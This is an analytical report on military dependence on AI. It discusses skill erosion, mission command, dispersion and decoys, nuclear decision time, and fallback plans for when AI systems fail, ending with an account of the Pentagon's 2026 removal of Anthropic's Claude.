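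Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can help people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed only some of them to use AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

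The best evidence that a chatbot's design affects learning is a trial, summarised by Fan, of about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Access to an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores. Researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference did not arise because keener students chose the better tool.

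### Could AI hollow out the US military?

Emelia Probasco, who wrote the study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, warns in the title of a Foreign Affairs essay of 20 August 2026 that AI could hollow out the US armed forces. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), the essay examines how the Pentagon's use of more capable systems in operations and training affects decision-making and human judgment. Defense One quotes the French admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, as saying that using AI more means using one's brain "in a different way".

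The damage from ending manual training takes years to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Suppose officers serve for 20 years and start checking other people's plans after 12. If a force switches its training entirely to software this year, every checker will have learned to plan by hand until year 12, but by then about 60 percent of officers will never have learned to. If the force reversed the decision in year 12, the next manually trained checkers would not be ready until year 24.

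Commanders would get little warning of declining skill from work done with AI. In the puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people could ask for AI help only in the middle phase. After the help was removed, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 puzzles a minute correctly, against 3.86 for those who had not. The first group's scores with AI overestimated what they could do alone. Weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked for help, but either way, a commander who saw only a unit's assisted work would overestimate its unaided ability.

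Armed forces often drop old skills, and are arguably usually right to, because practicing with slide rules would take time away from electronic warfare training. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with an AI query or a web search. They kept questions on reading code and finding errors, which people need to be able to do to supervise AI. In a headquarters, an officer can safely forget the format of a fuel request if she can still see that a plan sends fuel trucks over a bridge too weak for them. War on the Rocks makes a similar distinction and favors keeping the people who coordinate information and are accountable for it.

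This reply depends on people being able to learn to check plans without having written any. Some developers in the experiment learned by fixing their own errors, which suggests that doing the work matters. But the highest scores, averaging 86 percent, came from people who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. If that result held up in a larger trial, officers might learn judgment by analyzing machine-made plans, and a force could drop much more of the manual work. Until someone runs that trial with planners, dropping plan-writing altogether seems rash.

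### How the Navy dropped the stars and took them back

The US Navy has already gone through one such reversal, with celestial navigation. A sailor uses a sextant to measure a star's angle above the horizon. If the angle is 40 degrees, the ship is 50 degrees of arc from the point on Earth directly below the star. Each degree is 60 nautical miles, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 3,000 nautical miles around that point. The sailor repeats this with one or two more stars, and the ship's position is where the circles cross. The sailor also needs an almanac and an accurate clock, since an error of four seconds can shift the result by a nautical mile. This method usually gives a position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within metres.

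In 1998 the Naval Academy announced that it was dropping its celestial navigation course. GPS was faster and far more accurate. The academy restored some instruction in the 2015–16 academic year because of fears that an enemy could hack or jam GPS. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, of its navigation department, told the Capital Gazette that relying on computers left no backup.

Celestial navigation was fairly easy to revive after 17 years because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its graduates needed it for their Coast Guard licences. Students can also check a sight against GPS and know within minutes how far off they were. An analyst who decides that a building is a barracks may never find out whether she was right, so a force that stopped teaching target analysis for 17 years might find it much harder to revive.

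The academy's restored lessons in celestial navigation were also much shorter than the old course. If they take three hours, teaching a class of 1,000 takes 3,000 student-hours, whereas a 40-hour course would take 40,000. But a student who has three hours of lessons and never takes a sight at sea will probably forget most of the method. The short lessons maintain a supply of officers who have seen the method and could relearn it. To navigate by the stars on the day GPS fails, a ship needs a sextant, printed tables, and someone on board who takes sights regularly.

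### What practice costs

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. Half an hour of an eight-hour shift is about 6 percent of an analyst's time. If she handles ten targets an hour with software and one without, her daily output would fall from 80 targets to 75.5, still more than nine times the 8 she could handle without software.

To measure the software's errors, a commander needs analysts to judge a random sample of targets without its help. This work also gives the analysts some of the practice they need to keep their skills. At five minutes per target, 20 analysts could judge 100 targets in 25 minutes.

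Unaided work alone may not be enough to preserve skill. If the drop in Poland was real, it happened even though the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through using it and getting feedback on the results, so someone has to tell analysts which judgments were wrong. Checking 100 answers against fresh evidence could easily take longer than producing them.

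People could maintain rarely needed skills through refresher courses instead. Suppose, for illustration, that planners lose half of a skill in a year without use and that two days of exercises restore it. A yearly refresher would take about 1 percent of their working days, and the skill would fall to 50 percent before each course. Refreshers every three months would take nearly 4 percent and keep the skill above 84 percent.

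The equipment for such exercises can be simple or very expensive. Bainbridge thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that accurate fast reactions required a realistic one. Practising staff planning by hand may need only maps, a radio and an instructor who has hidden an error in the intelligence. A missile-defence crew needs a simulator that reproduces its screens and timing. No exercise can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies, not set responses.

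Officer schools could teach students to work without AI tools before introducing them. Four weeks of this would take up a tenth of a 40-week course and displace other teaching. The experiments on programmers and students support this approach only indirectly, because they varied access to AI rather than the order in which people learned. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, prefer to bring AI into the classroom in ways that keep students thinking. The Turkish results suggest that a school's software could do this by giving hints and withholding finished plans. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. AI that criticises officers' own plans could give them more practice per hour of instructor time.

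A final test without AI would show whether the teaching had worked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational study of 10,419 competitive programmers, provides some support for such tests. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI while practicing tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests. One explanation is that qualifying for the contests filters out people who use AI as a substitute for practice. A test would only identify officers who have not learned, not teach them, but it might take half a day and would give students a reason to do the work themselves.

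A force can also keep specialists for skills that most people no longer need. One post staffed around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person also needs leave and training. This reduces the savings from a smaller headquarters. Specialists who only wait for a breakdown will also lose their skills, so they need to work on real cases, perhaps those on which analysts and software disagree. They could also teach the refresher courses, so the force would not need to find other instructors for a skill that nobody else has kept.

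Officers need separate practice in keeping track of the current situation, because no course can teach them where the front line is today. Each shift could brief the next for 15 minutes with the software closed, using a map that people update by hand. This takes about 3 percent of an eight-hour shift for each person present, plus the time to update the map. The briefing will seem pointless in a quiet week, because the software's map will nearly always be better.

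## Organising forces so that fewer decisions need a machine

Planners who keep up their skills and their paper map can still face more decisions than they have time to make. A force can reduce the number that reach them by letting subordinates settle more questions themselves. It can also arrange its units and weapons so that waiting does less harm, which gives everyone longer to decide.

### What a superior leaves out of an order

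Mission command does the first of these. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to Prussian reformers who had lost to Napoleon at Jena. They realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. In the system they developed, a superior gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a deadline, and the subordinate planned the rest. The Prussians expected leaders to act on what they saw, even if that meant going against earlier instructions.

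The manual also quotes American field regulations from 1905, which warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change before then. Radio later removed most of that delay, but an enemy can restore it by jamming.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) combines central planning with decentralised execution and delegates authority to "the lowest level appropriate". A senior headquarters still decides which river to cross and when, while the units at the river decide how to cross it.

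This cuts message traffic because the person who sees the situation no longer has to describe it to somebody else and wait for an answer. Headquarters has less to read, so it has less need for software to read it. In Galbraith's and van Creveld's terms, the force has reduced the information it needs.

### One river crossing, commanded twice

Suppose a division will attack a town at dawn, and one of its brigades has to get three battalions across a river during the night. Each battalion has three companies, some boats and a bridge, and all three battalions share the brigade's artillery.

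Under detailed orders, brigade headquarters chooses each crossing site and the battalions ask before starting each step. Under mission command, the brigade commander tells each battalion to be across by five o'clock with enough vehicles to hold the road to the town, so that the division can attack along it. She also forbids crossing south of the old mill, because artillery will be firing there.

The table counts the messages for one battalion in this invented case. A request counts as a report.

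| Step | Detailed orders: reports | Detailed orders: approvals | Mission command: reports | Mission command: approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three sites | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Call for artillery fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send three companies across | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the bridge because the bank is too soft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Send the vehicles over | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupy the high ground beyond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
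| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Detailed orders take 18 messages, while mission command takes five. Across three battalions, the brigade has to give 24 approvals under detailed orders but only three under mission command. At ten minutes each, one officer would need four hours for the 24 approvals and half an hour for the three. An officer with four hours of approvals to give in one night has good reason to want software that summarises the reports and recommends answers.

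Three battalion commanders now make the other decisions at the same time, and a commander standing on a soft riverbank can tell that it is soft without an image-recognition model.

Jamming widens the difference. If each message has a 90 percent chance of getting through, all 18 messages under detailed orders arrive only 15 percent of the time. Under mission command, the battalion has to wait only for the answer to its artillery request, and that exchange succeeds 81 percent of the time. The other three reports only keep the brigade informed. In practice, people would resend lost messages, so jamming would mostly cause delay. That delay would be much longer under detailed orders.

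### What local freedom costs

The artillery request stayed in the table because all three battalions need the same guns. The problem is worse with long-range missiles, since a force may have very few of them. Ukraine has to ration its American long-range missiles, as Bolton and Nagl (2026) note in *Innovation and Adaptation*, a US Army War College study of the war's third year.

Suppose a corps has 12 such missiles and gives four to each of three divisions. One division then finds eight targets and the others find one each. The first division runs out with four targets left, while six missiles sit unused elsewhere. If the corps had kept all 12, it could have hit all ten targets but would have had to handle ten requests. If it had given each division two missiles and kept six in reserve, it could have hit all ten with only six requests, though a different spread of targets might need another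 split.

Somebody at corps headquarters still has to compare requests from different divisions, and software that ranks targets is most useful for decisions like these. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* similarly argues that networks linking many dispersed sensors and weapons need more coordination, and that without it their flexibility can turn into incoherence.

Junior leaders also vary in judgment. Suppose the brigade commander picks good crossing sites 90 percent of the time, while each battalion commander, choosing independently, does so 80 percent of the time. If the brigade commander chooses, all three crossings succeed 90 percent of the time and all three fail otherwise. If the battalion commanders choose, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time, but at least one succeeds over 99 percent of the time. The division should therefore let the battalion commanders choose if it needs only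 one route to the town.

Governments have reason to keep some decisions for themselves, however good local judgment is. No president would want a ship's captain to decide alone whether to board a Chinese vessel. A superior can list what subordinates may not do, like the brigade commander's rule about the mill, but the list has to stay short or subordinates will start asking for permission again.

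Mission command also requires competent subordinates and superiors who trust them, and armies find this hard to maintain in peacetime. According to the U.S. Army, General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training command, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training, which had left junior leaders too few chances to lead. A lieutenant who has needed permission for everything in barracks is unlikely to use her initiative in combat.

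### Local initiative in Ukraine

Ukraine's army had started to delegate decisions to lower ranks before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, defence minister from 2019 to 2020, told Fortune (2022) that this was partly why Kyiv did not fall within days. In the Kharkiv counteroffensive that year, junior commanders exploited weak points in the Russian lines without waiting for approval, according to the think tank CEPA. Ukraine's chief sergeant, Oleksandr Kosynskyi, argues in ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025) that circumstances change faster than anyone can communicate orders, which is much the same reason the Prussians gave for mission command.

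Zagorodnyuk and Kosynskyi are describing their own side, so they have an interest in contrasting it favourably with Russia. The contrast is also less clear in practice. CEPA reports that Ukrainian commanders have complained of a return to Soviet-style, top-down habits since the front stabilised. A static front may encourage this, because senior officers have the time and the communications links to interfere.

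Ukrainian initiative also depends heavily on software. Delta, the army's shared digital map, combines reports from many sensors, and Bolton and Nagl credit it with speeding up decisions. They also write that AI tools helped Ukrainian units at Bakhmut act more independently, while centralised command still hampered Russian units with similar tools. On this evidence, mission command reduces the need for machine output at headquarters but may increase it at the front. Mission command also does not guarantee victory. The Russians won at Avdiivka in early 2024 by massing more troops and accepting far higher casualties.

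Russia then lost much of its own connectivity. In early February 2026 SpaceX began switching off unregistered terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, which Russian troops had been using without authorisation. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the company also cut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to prevent their use on attack drones. On 10 February Russia's internet censor slowed Telegram, the messaging app many Russian soldiers relied on.

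Ukraine's general staff recorded 338 engagements on 1 February. From 2 to 8 February the daily figure never rose above 200, according to The Insider. One busy day is a poor baseline, but the drop came before Telegram was slowed down, so the slowdown cannot explain it. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, though official Ukrainian sources did not comment.

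Low (2026) argues in a blog post, *Russia's Top-Down Command Exacerbates Comms Loss, Ukraine Assault Gains*, that the effect was so large because Russian officers need permission before they do anything. The river crossing suggests how that could happen. But Ukraine did not lose Starlink in the same week, so nobody can compare how the two armies coped. The Insider found that the loss did the most harm to Russia's ability to fire at moving targets behind the front, which requires fast communication in any army. An Estonian intelligence chief quoted by RBC-Ukraine agreed that fire control had suffered, but said the Russian chain of command had not collapsed.

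The episode is therefore better evidence of what an army loses when it depends on a network than of how much mission command would have saved. Ukrainian units also use Starlink, so they face the same risk.

### Couriers and signal lamps in Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known test of fighting with few electronic messages is an American exercise from July and August 2002. According to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people and 42 linked computer models. US Joint Forces Command used the exercise, whose scenario was set in 2007, to find out whether a highly networked force could win quickly. One idea it tested, the "operational net assessment", was to pool intelligence about an enemy's forces, politics and economy and predict the effects of American actions.

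Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the opposing Red side, which played a rogue general's forces on the Persian Gulf. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public in 2024, when the Pentagon declassified part of it, eleven years after the first request, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

Van Riper knew that the American side, Blue, could intercept electronic messages. He gave his commanders mission-type orders and relied on people who had worked together for years and could guess each other's intentions. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages. At airfields, control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. He wanted to be "in command" of his forces while they operated outside his direct control. The exercise staff who modelled the effects of Blue's attacks assumed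 that once his communications were destroyed, he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on his methods.

Red then struck first, with missiles, aircraft and boats, and sank much of Blue's fleet. A retired naval officer assessed the damage as severe, but the exercise controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces in Van Riper's place. The controllers later scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands, so that Blue would have to attack only the other two.

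The Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) gives the official explanation. General William Kernan, who ran the command, agreed that the fleet had been sunk but blamed the simulation. Real ships were taking part in a landing exercise and had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast. The software moved the simulated fleet to match them, which put it within sight of Red's forces. The navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The simulated ships' defences had also started shooting at civilian traffic, so the organisers had turned them off.

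Kernan also defended the scripting. He denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance, and said that transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours and the troops could not wait for a simulated chemical attack to clear. The limited time is a good reason to restart an exercise after one side loses its fleet, but it does not address Van Riper's complaint that scripted events could not show whether the new concepts worked.

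Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a hobbyist's blog post, argues that Van Riper exploited the artificial starting positions, but acknowledges that its author could not establish what happened. In the comments, the author repeats a rumour that the simulated couriers delivered messages as fast as radio. If so, Red had the secrecy of couriers without the delay. A real motorcyclist averaging 60 kilometres an hour needs an hour and a half to carry an order 90 kilometres.

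Van Riper's own account supports a stronger objection. He followed his units through briefings with pictures from the simulation's screens, and visited his air, land and sea commanders in their rooms at the exercise. The organisers filtered out information about Blue, but he still knew where his own forces were. A real commander who relied on couriers would often have had information that was hours old.

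The exercise is still evidence that a force can prepare a large, coordinated first strike without much radio traffic, if it can choose the moment. It is much weaker evidence that couriers could manage a battle once the enemy starts to react, because the controllers took over Red's decisions within days.

Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, said that the operational net assessment had failed and that Blue's staff had no idea the attack was coming. Blue's commander did sense it, which Cash attributed partly to experience and partly to the new network that let commanders talk to one another almost around the clock. Experienced people therefore outperformed the analytical tool, but with help from another piece of technology.

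Cash also saw the network change who made decisions. Staff several levels down could hear the commander explain his intentions live, and they settled matters that would once have gone up to a general. But the network also let a general look three or four levels down and interfere, and Cash thought officers would need training to resist doing so.

### Buying time before the decision

Mission command reduces the number of decisions that reach headquarters. A force can also lengthen *T*, the time before a decision loses its value, by making itself harder to destroy while its commanders think.

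Suppose an air force keeps 40 aircraft at one base and gets an uncertain warning of a missile attack. If the commander waits for confirmation, she may lose all 40. With five aircraft at each of eight bases, she would lose at most five in an attack on one base, so she can risk waiting. But the air force would need eight sets of fuel stores, repair crews and air defences, and it would take more work to bring the aircraft together for a large operation.

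Concrete shelters and buried command posts have a similar effect, because a commander who expects to survive the first strike does not have to respond before it lands. This matters more as enemies target headquarters. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* interprets the Zapad 2025 exercise as a Russian shift towards deep strikes on command posts, airbases and supplies at the start of a war. Computing has to survive too, and Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, points out that AI decision-support systems need networks, data and electricity, which are among an enemy's first targets. A command post where people work from maps needs less protection than one that depends on a distant data centre.

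Decoys often cost less than concrete shelters. If a force hides ten missile launchers among 30 convincing fakes, an enemy with 20 missiles that cannot tell them apart will destroy five real launchers on average. Without the fakes, it could destroy all ten. The advantage lasts only until the enemy's sensors or software can distinguish the fakes from the real launchers. Bolton and Nagl want decoys and deception to be standard practice in every unit.

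Distance also gives units more time to respond. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to reach a headquarters 30 kilometres behind the front, and 40 minutes to reach one 120 kilometres back. But units that move back can do less. Ukrainian drones have pushed Russian artillery support and supply dumps further from the front, where they are safer but more Ukrainian positions are out of the artillery's range.

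Commanders can also make some decisions in advance. The brigade commander might tell a battalion to use the northern ford if its bridge is not open by three in the morning, so that it does not have to request approval then. She might forbid her air-defence crews to fire at a lone aircraft unless two radars identify it as a threat. That rule gives crews more time to assess a doubtful case, but it also delays the response to a real attacker, and an enemy who learns the rule may send aircraft one at a time. Rules that permit quick fire increase the risk of shooting down an aircraft that is not a threat, as happened in 2003 when a Patriot crew that had followed its rules of engagement shot down a British Tornado.

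### Nuclear weapons and the ten-minute decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Officers need some of that time to assess the warning, and crews need some to receive an order and launch. An American president might therefore have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire the country's own land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. Pledges that a human will make such decisions do not provide more time, and whoever decides will depend almost entirely on the warning system's reports.

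Early-warning systems can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that people now cite Petrov as the model of a human in the loop. But a procedure that depends on which officer is on duty offers little reassurance.

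Submarines reduce the pressure to fire on a warning because an enemy cannot easily find them. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in fixed silos and eight submarines at sea with 80 warheads each. If its leader waits and the attack is real, the country loses up to 400 warheads but still has 640 with which to retaliate. Firing on a false warning would start a nuclear war. Waiting also gives the leader evidence that does not come from the warning computer, because a real attack would produce nuclear explosions.

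Some advocates of lower alert levels would go further and make it physically impossible to launch the land-based missiles within minutes, for example by storing their warheads elsewhere. Critics answer that this could make a crisis more dangerous, because if both sides started to put their warheads back, each might fear that the other would finish first and attack. They add that an enemy could be more confident of destroying missiles that could not launch in time, and that inspectors would struggle to confirm that every warhead was in storage.

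Critics also doubt that a country should rely entirely on submarines. Better sensors might one day find them, and their crews still need an order from someone with authority. An attack on the capital could kill the leader before she gives one, so hidden weapons reduce the pressure to decide quickly only if the command system survives too. Britain prepares for this by having each prime minister write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can make this decision without time pressure, but nobody can revise it after the attack.

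Finally, critics correctly point out that a missile's readiness to launch does not oblige anyone to launch it. A country with hidden submarines and a command system that can survive an attack could therefore leave its missiles as they are, but plan and train to wait out an attack before responding. This milder change would give leaders most of the extra time they would gain from removing warheads, without the danger of a race to put them back. The country would have to accept that it would probably lose its silos, and its leaders might abandon the plan in a crisis. A country with a few missiles in known locations does not have this option, because it could lose every weapon it has while waiting.

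### When the missile is already on its way

These methods give little help to the crew with 16 seconds to launch an interceptor. Spreading out a fleet limits how many ships one salvo can hit, but the crew of each targeted ship still has only seconds. Decoys may draw the missile away, if something launches them in time. Once the captain has authority to fire, mission command cannot shorten the delay further, because what remains is the crew's reaction time.

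Advance rules do apply here, but software carries them out. People can take hours or days beforehand to decide when to switch the system on, which directions it may fire in and what it must never engage. The settings should suit the threat, unlike the Patriots' largely automatic mode in 2003.

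## Fallback modes when an AI system fails or is withdrawn

Even a force that leaves few decisions to software needs a plan in case the software stops working or its users stop trusting it. It can switch to another AI system, simpler software or manual methods, each of which works for some failures but not others.

### Another model, a simpler program or people

A headquarters can switch to a different AI model that does the same job and keep most of its speed. It can also use simpler software, which applies fixed rules that people wrote and can read. Such software might list every proposed target within 500 metres of a school. It cannot summarise an intercepted conversation, but it can run on a laptop. In manual working, people select and compare for themselves, and use a map or spreadsheet only to record their decisions.

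| Problem | Another AI system | Simpler software | Manual working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws its model | Works | Works | Works |
| An enemy destroys the data centre | Works if it runs somewhere else | Works on a local computer | Works with local or printed data |
| Power and networks fail | Stops | Works until the battery runs out | Works with printed data |
| The target database is out of date | Repeats the error | Repeats the error | Repeats the error unless people have other evidence |

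Switching systems does nothing about a wrong database. At Minab, a second model reading the same entry would also have found a military facility.

Two AI systems can also share a weakness. Suppose each is out of action on 5 percent of days. If their failures are independent, both will be down on about one day a year. But if two of those five percentage points come from a network that both systems use, both will be down on seven or eight days a year. Using a second company's model protects a force against a dispute with the first company, but if both models run in the same data centre, a single missile strike could disable both.

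### From radios to decisions

Soldiers expect their radios to fail, so many units list four ways of sending a message, in order of preference. American forces call this a PACE plan, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The table shows a hypothetical plan for a battalion's messages and a similar one for choosing targets.

| Step | Sending a message | Choosing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Satellite data link | The usual AI system |
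| Alternate | Line-of-sight radio | Another company's AI system, on different computers |
| Contingency | Shortwave radio | A rule-based program on a local computer |
| Emergency | Courier | People with printed files and a map |

The communication methods on a good fallback list don't share weaknesses. A satellite phone would be a poor alternate to the data link, because one jammer might stop both. The people at each end also need the same list. If a battalion switches to shortwave while its brigade is still listening on another radio, neither will hear the other.

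An ordered list of fallback modes for making decisions is of little use unless someone has also settled when to move from one to the next. For an outage, the trigger can be simple, such as ten minutes without an answer from the system. Without a trigger, staff may keep waiting because they expect the software to come back at any moment.

A named duty officer on each shift has to declare the switch to manual working. If only a general can do it, the staff may lose an hour trying to reach her, and the jamming that stopped the software may have cut her off too. The duty officer also needs to know that nobody will punish a false alarm, because switching by mistake visibly reduces output, whereas a faulty system may seem to work for days.

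The data have to stay readable without the software. One-page files on 1,000 targets fill two packs of printer paper. If a headquarters prints them at six in the morning and the system fails at four in the afternoon, the printouts are ten hours old, so each page should show the time of its latest evidence.

People who take over from the software also need to know what it was doing. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude, developers faced losing the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. People can take over such an agent's job only if someone has written down in ordinary language what it looks for.

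Finally, staff have to rehearse the switch, partly because they lose skills they do not use.

### When the system runs but is wrong

A radio operator usually knows when a message has failed because nobody acknowledges it, and a blank screen is just as obvious. But a system that produces plausible wrong answers looks much like one that works, so the ten-minute rule will never trigger a switch to the fallback.

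Sample checks can also trigger the switch to a fallback mode. Suppose a targeting cell, the team that prepares target decisions, gets 80 outputs a day from its software and checks ten at random against independent evidence. It switches if at least three are wrong. At a normal error rate of 5 percent, this causes a false alarm about once every three months. If the error rate jumps to 30 percent, the check has a 62 percent chance of catching the change each day and takes a little over a day and a half on average. The cell receives 24 wrong outputs a day until then. If the error rate only doubles to 10 percent, the check takes about two weeks on average.

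A second AI system could help staff detect a failure sooner. If both systems answer the same 80 yes-or-no questions each day, and each is independently wrong 5 percent of the time, they will disagree about eight times a day. If one system's error rate rises to 30 percent, they will disagree about 26 times, which staff should notice on the first day. But disagreement does not show which system is wrong, and both may give the same wrong answer if they use the same outdated entry, so the cell still needs its ten checks against other evidence.

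The cause of the fault determines which fallback will help. If an update has damaged one model, switching to another model may be enough. If an enemy is feeding false radio signals to the headquarters, a replacement model will receive them too, so the staff may need people who can observe the site by other means.

### Eighty decisions a day, then twenty

Suppose the cell handles 80 decisions a day with AI and 20 without. A fourfold drop is plausible, since one team in the Air Force's May 2026 trial worked five or six times faster with software. The cell's four officers each work ten hours a day, so each unaided decision takes two hours of an officer's time. The table shows what the commander might keep.

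| Kind of decision | Requests a day | Handled without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Support for troops under attack | 8 | 8 |
| Reports of civilians near an approved target | 6 | 6 |
| Strikes on mobile rocket launchers | 16 | 6 |
| Strikes on fixed buildings | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

If the commander has not chosen in advance, the officers may take requests as they arrive. They would then deal with only about two of the eight requests from troops under attack. They could instead read every request first and pick out the urgent ones, but at six minutes each this would take eight of their 40 hours and leave time for only 16 decisions.

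They might also try to keep up with all 80, which would leave 30 minutes for each decision instead of two hours, and verification is the easiest part to skip. With a limit of 20, they may leave the rest alone.

The units sending requests also need the list. A brigade that knows nobody will consider fixed buildings can stop asking about them and plan a route around the one it considers a threat. Otherwise, unanswered requests pile up at 60 a day. If the software returns after three days, somebody has to sort through 180 requests, many of them out of date.

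Under this list, the cell ignores ten reported launchers a day, and some of those will fire. A longer outage would require a different list, because an ammunition depot that can wait until tomorrow may matter a great deal by next week. The list cannot include anything people are too slow to do. For the ship's crew with 16 seconds to launch an interceptor, the only useful fallback is another automatic defence.

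### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace an important AI model, Anthropic's Claude, in the middle of a war. Analysts had used Claude and other models with Maven to identify possible targets. The US government had used Anthropic's tools since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies doing classified work, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline.

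The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use Anthropic's software for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about possible future use.

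Accounts of how much Anthropic prohibited also differ. In March its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company's only concerns were those two uses. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's general usage policy did prohibit weapons development, as the Congressional Research Service says, but it was reportedly willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon.

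After President Trump's order of 27 February, Hegseth had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the department keep a company's products out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The government normally reserves it for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

The deadline moved several times. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* first reported that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove the products within 180 days, which gave them until 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) then obtained a second memo, stamped 2 April, that set a new 180-day period. If the period began that day, it ended on 29 September.

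Davies wanted Anthropic's products removed from nuclear and missile-defence systems first. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that she also allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists", if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. That condition resembles the test for reliance, although an "alternative" could be another AI model or a person. A count of the exemptions would help show where the Pentagon could not do without Claude. A lawyer who advises contractors expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

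Removing Claude from Maven was difficult because Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the platform's prompts and automated workflows. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites a source who said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the tools in use over Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

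Some staff stalled, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One official told Reuters that people were now doing some tasks, including searches of large datasets, manually with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times.

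The move went faster than that. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, including the Maven work "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Trump's order. Saunders may have overestimated the work, or the Pentagon may have shortened its certification process.

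The BBC's sources, however, said that the department had still been using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. This does not directly contradict Michael, because the last uses may have been outside Maven. But such recent use is hard to explain if the Maven transition had ended months earlier and left little else to move. In November Michael said only that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic had refused to do, which does not rule out other uses.

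The legal dispute continues. In August a California court struck down one designation, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, MeriTalk and other outlets reported. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

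### Other models, not people

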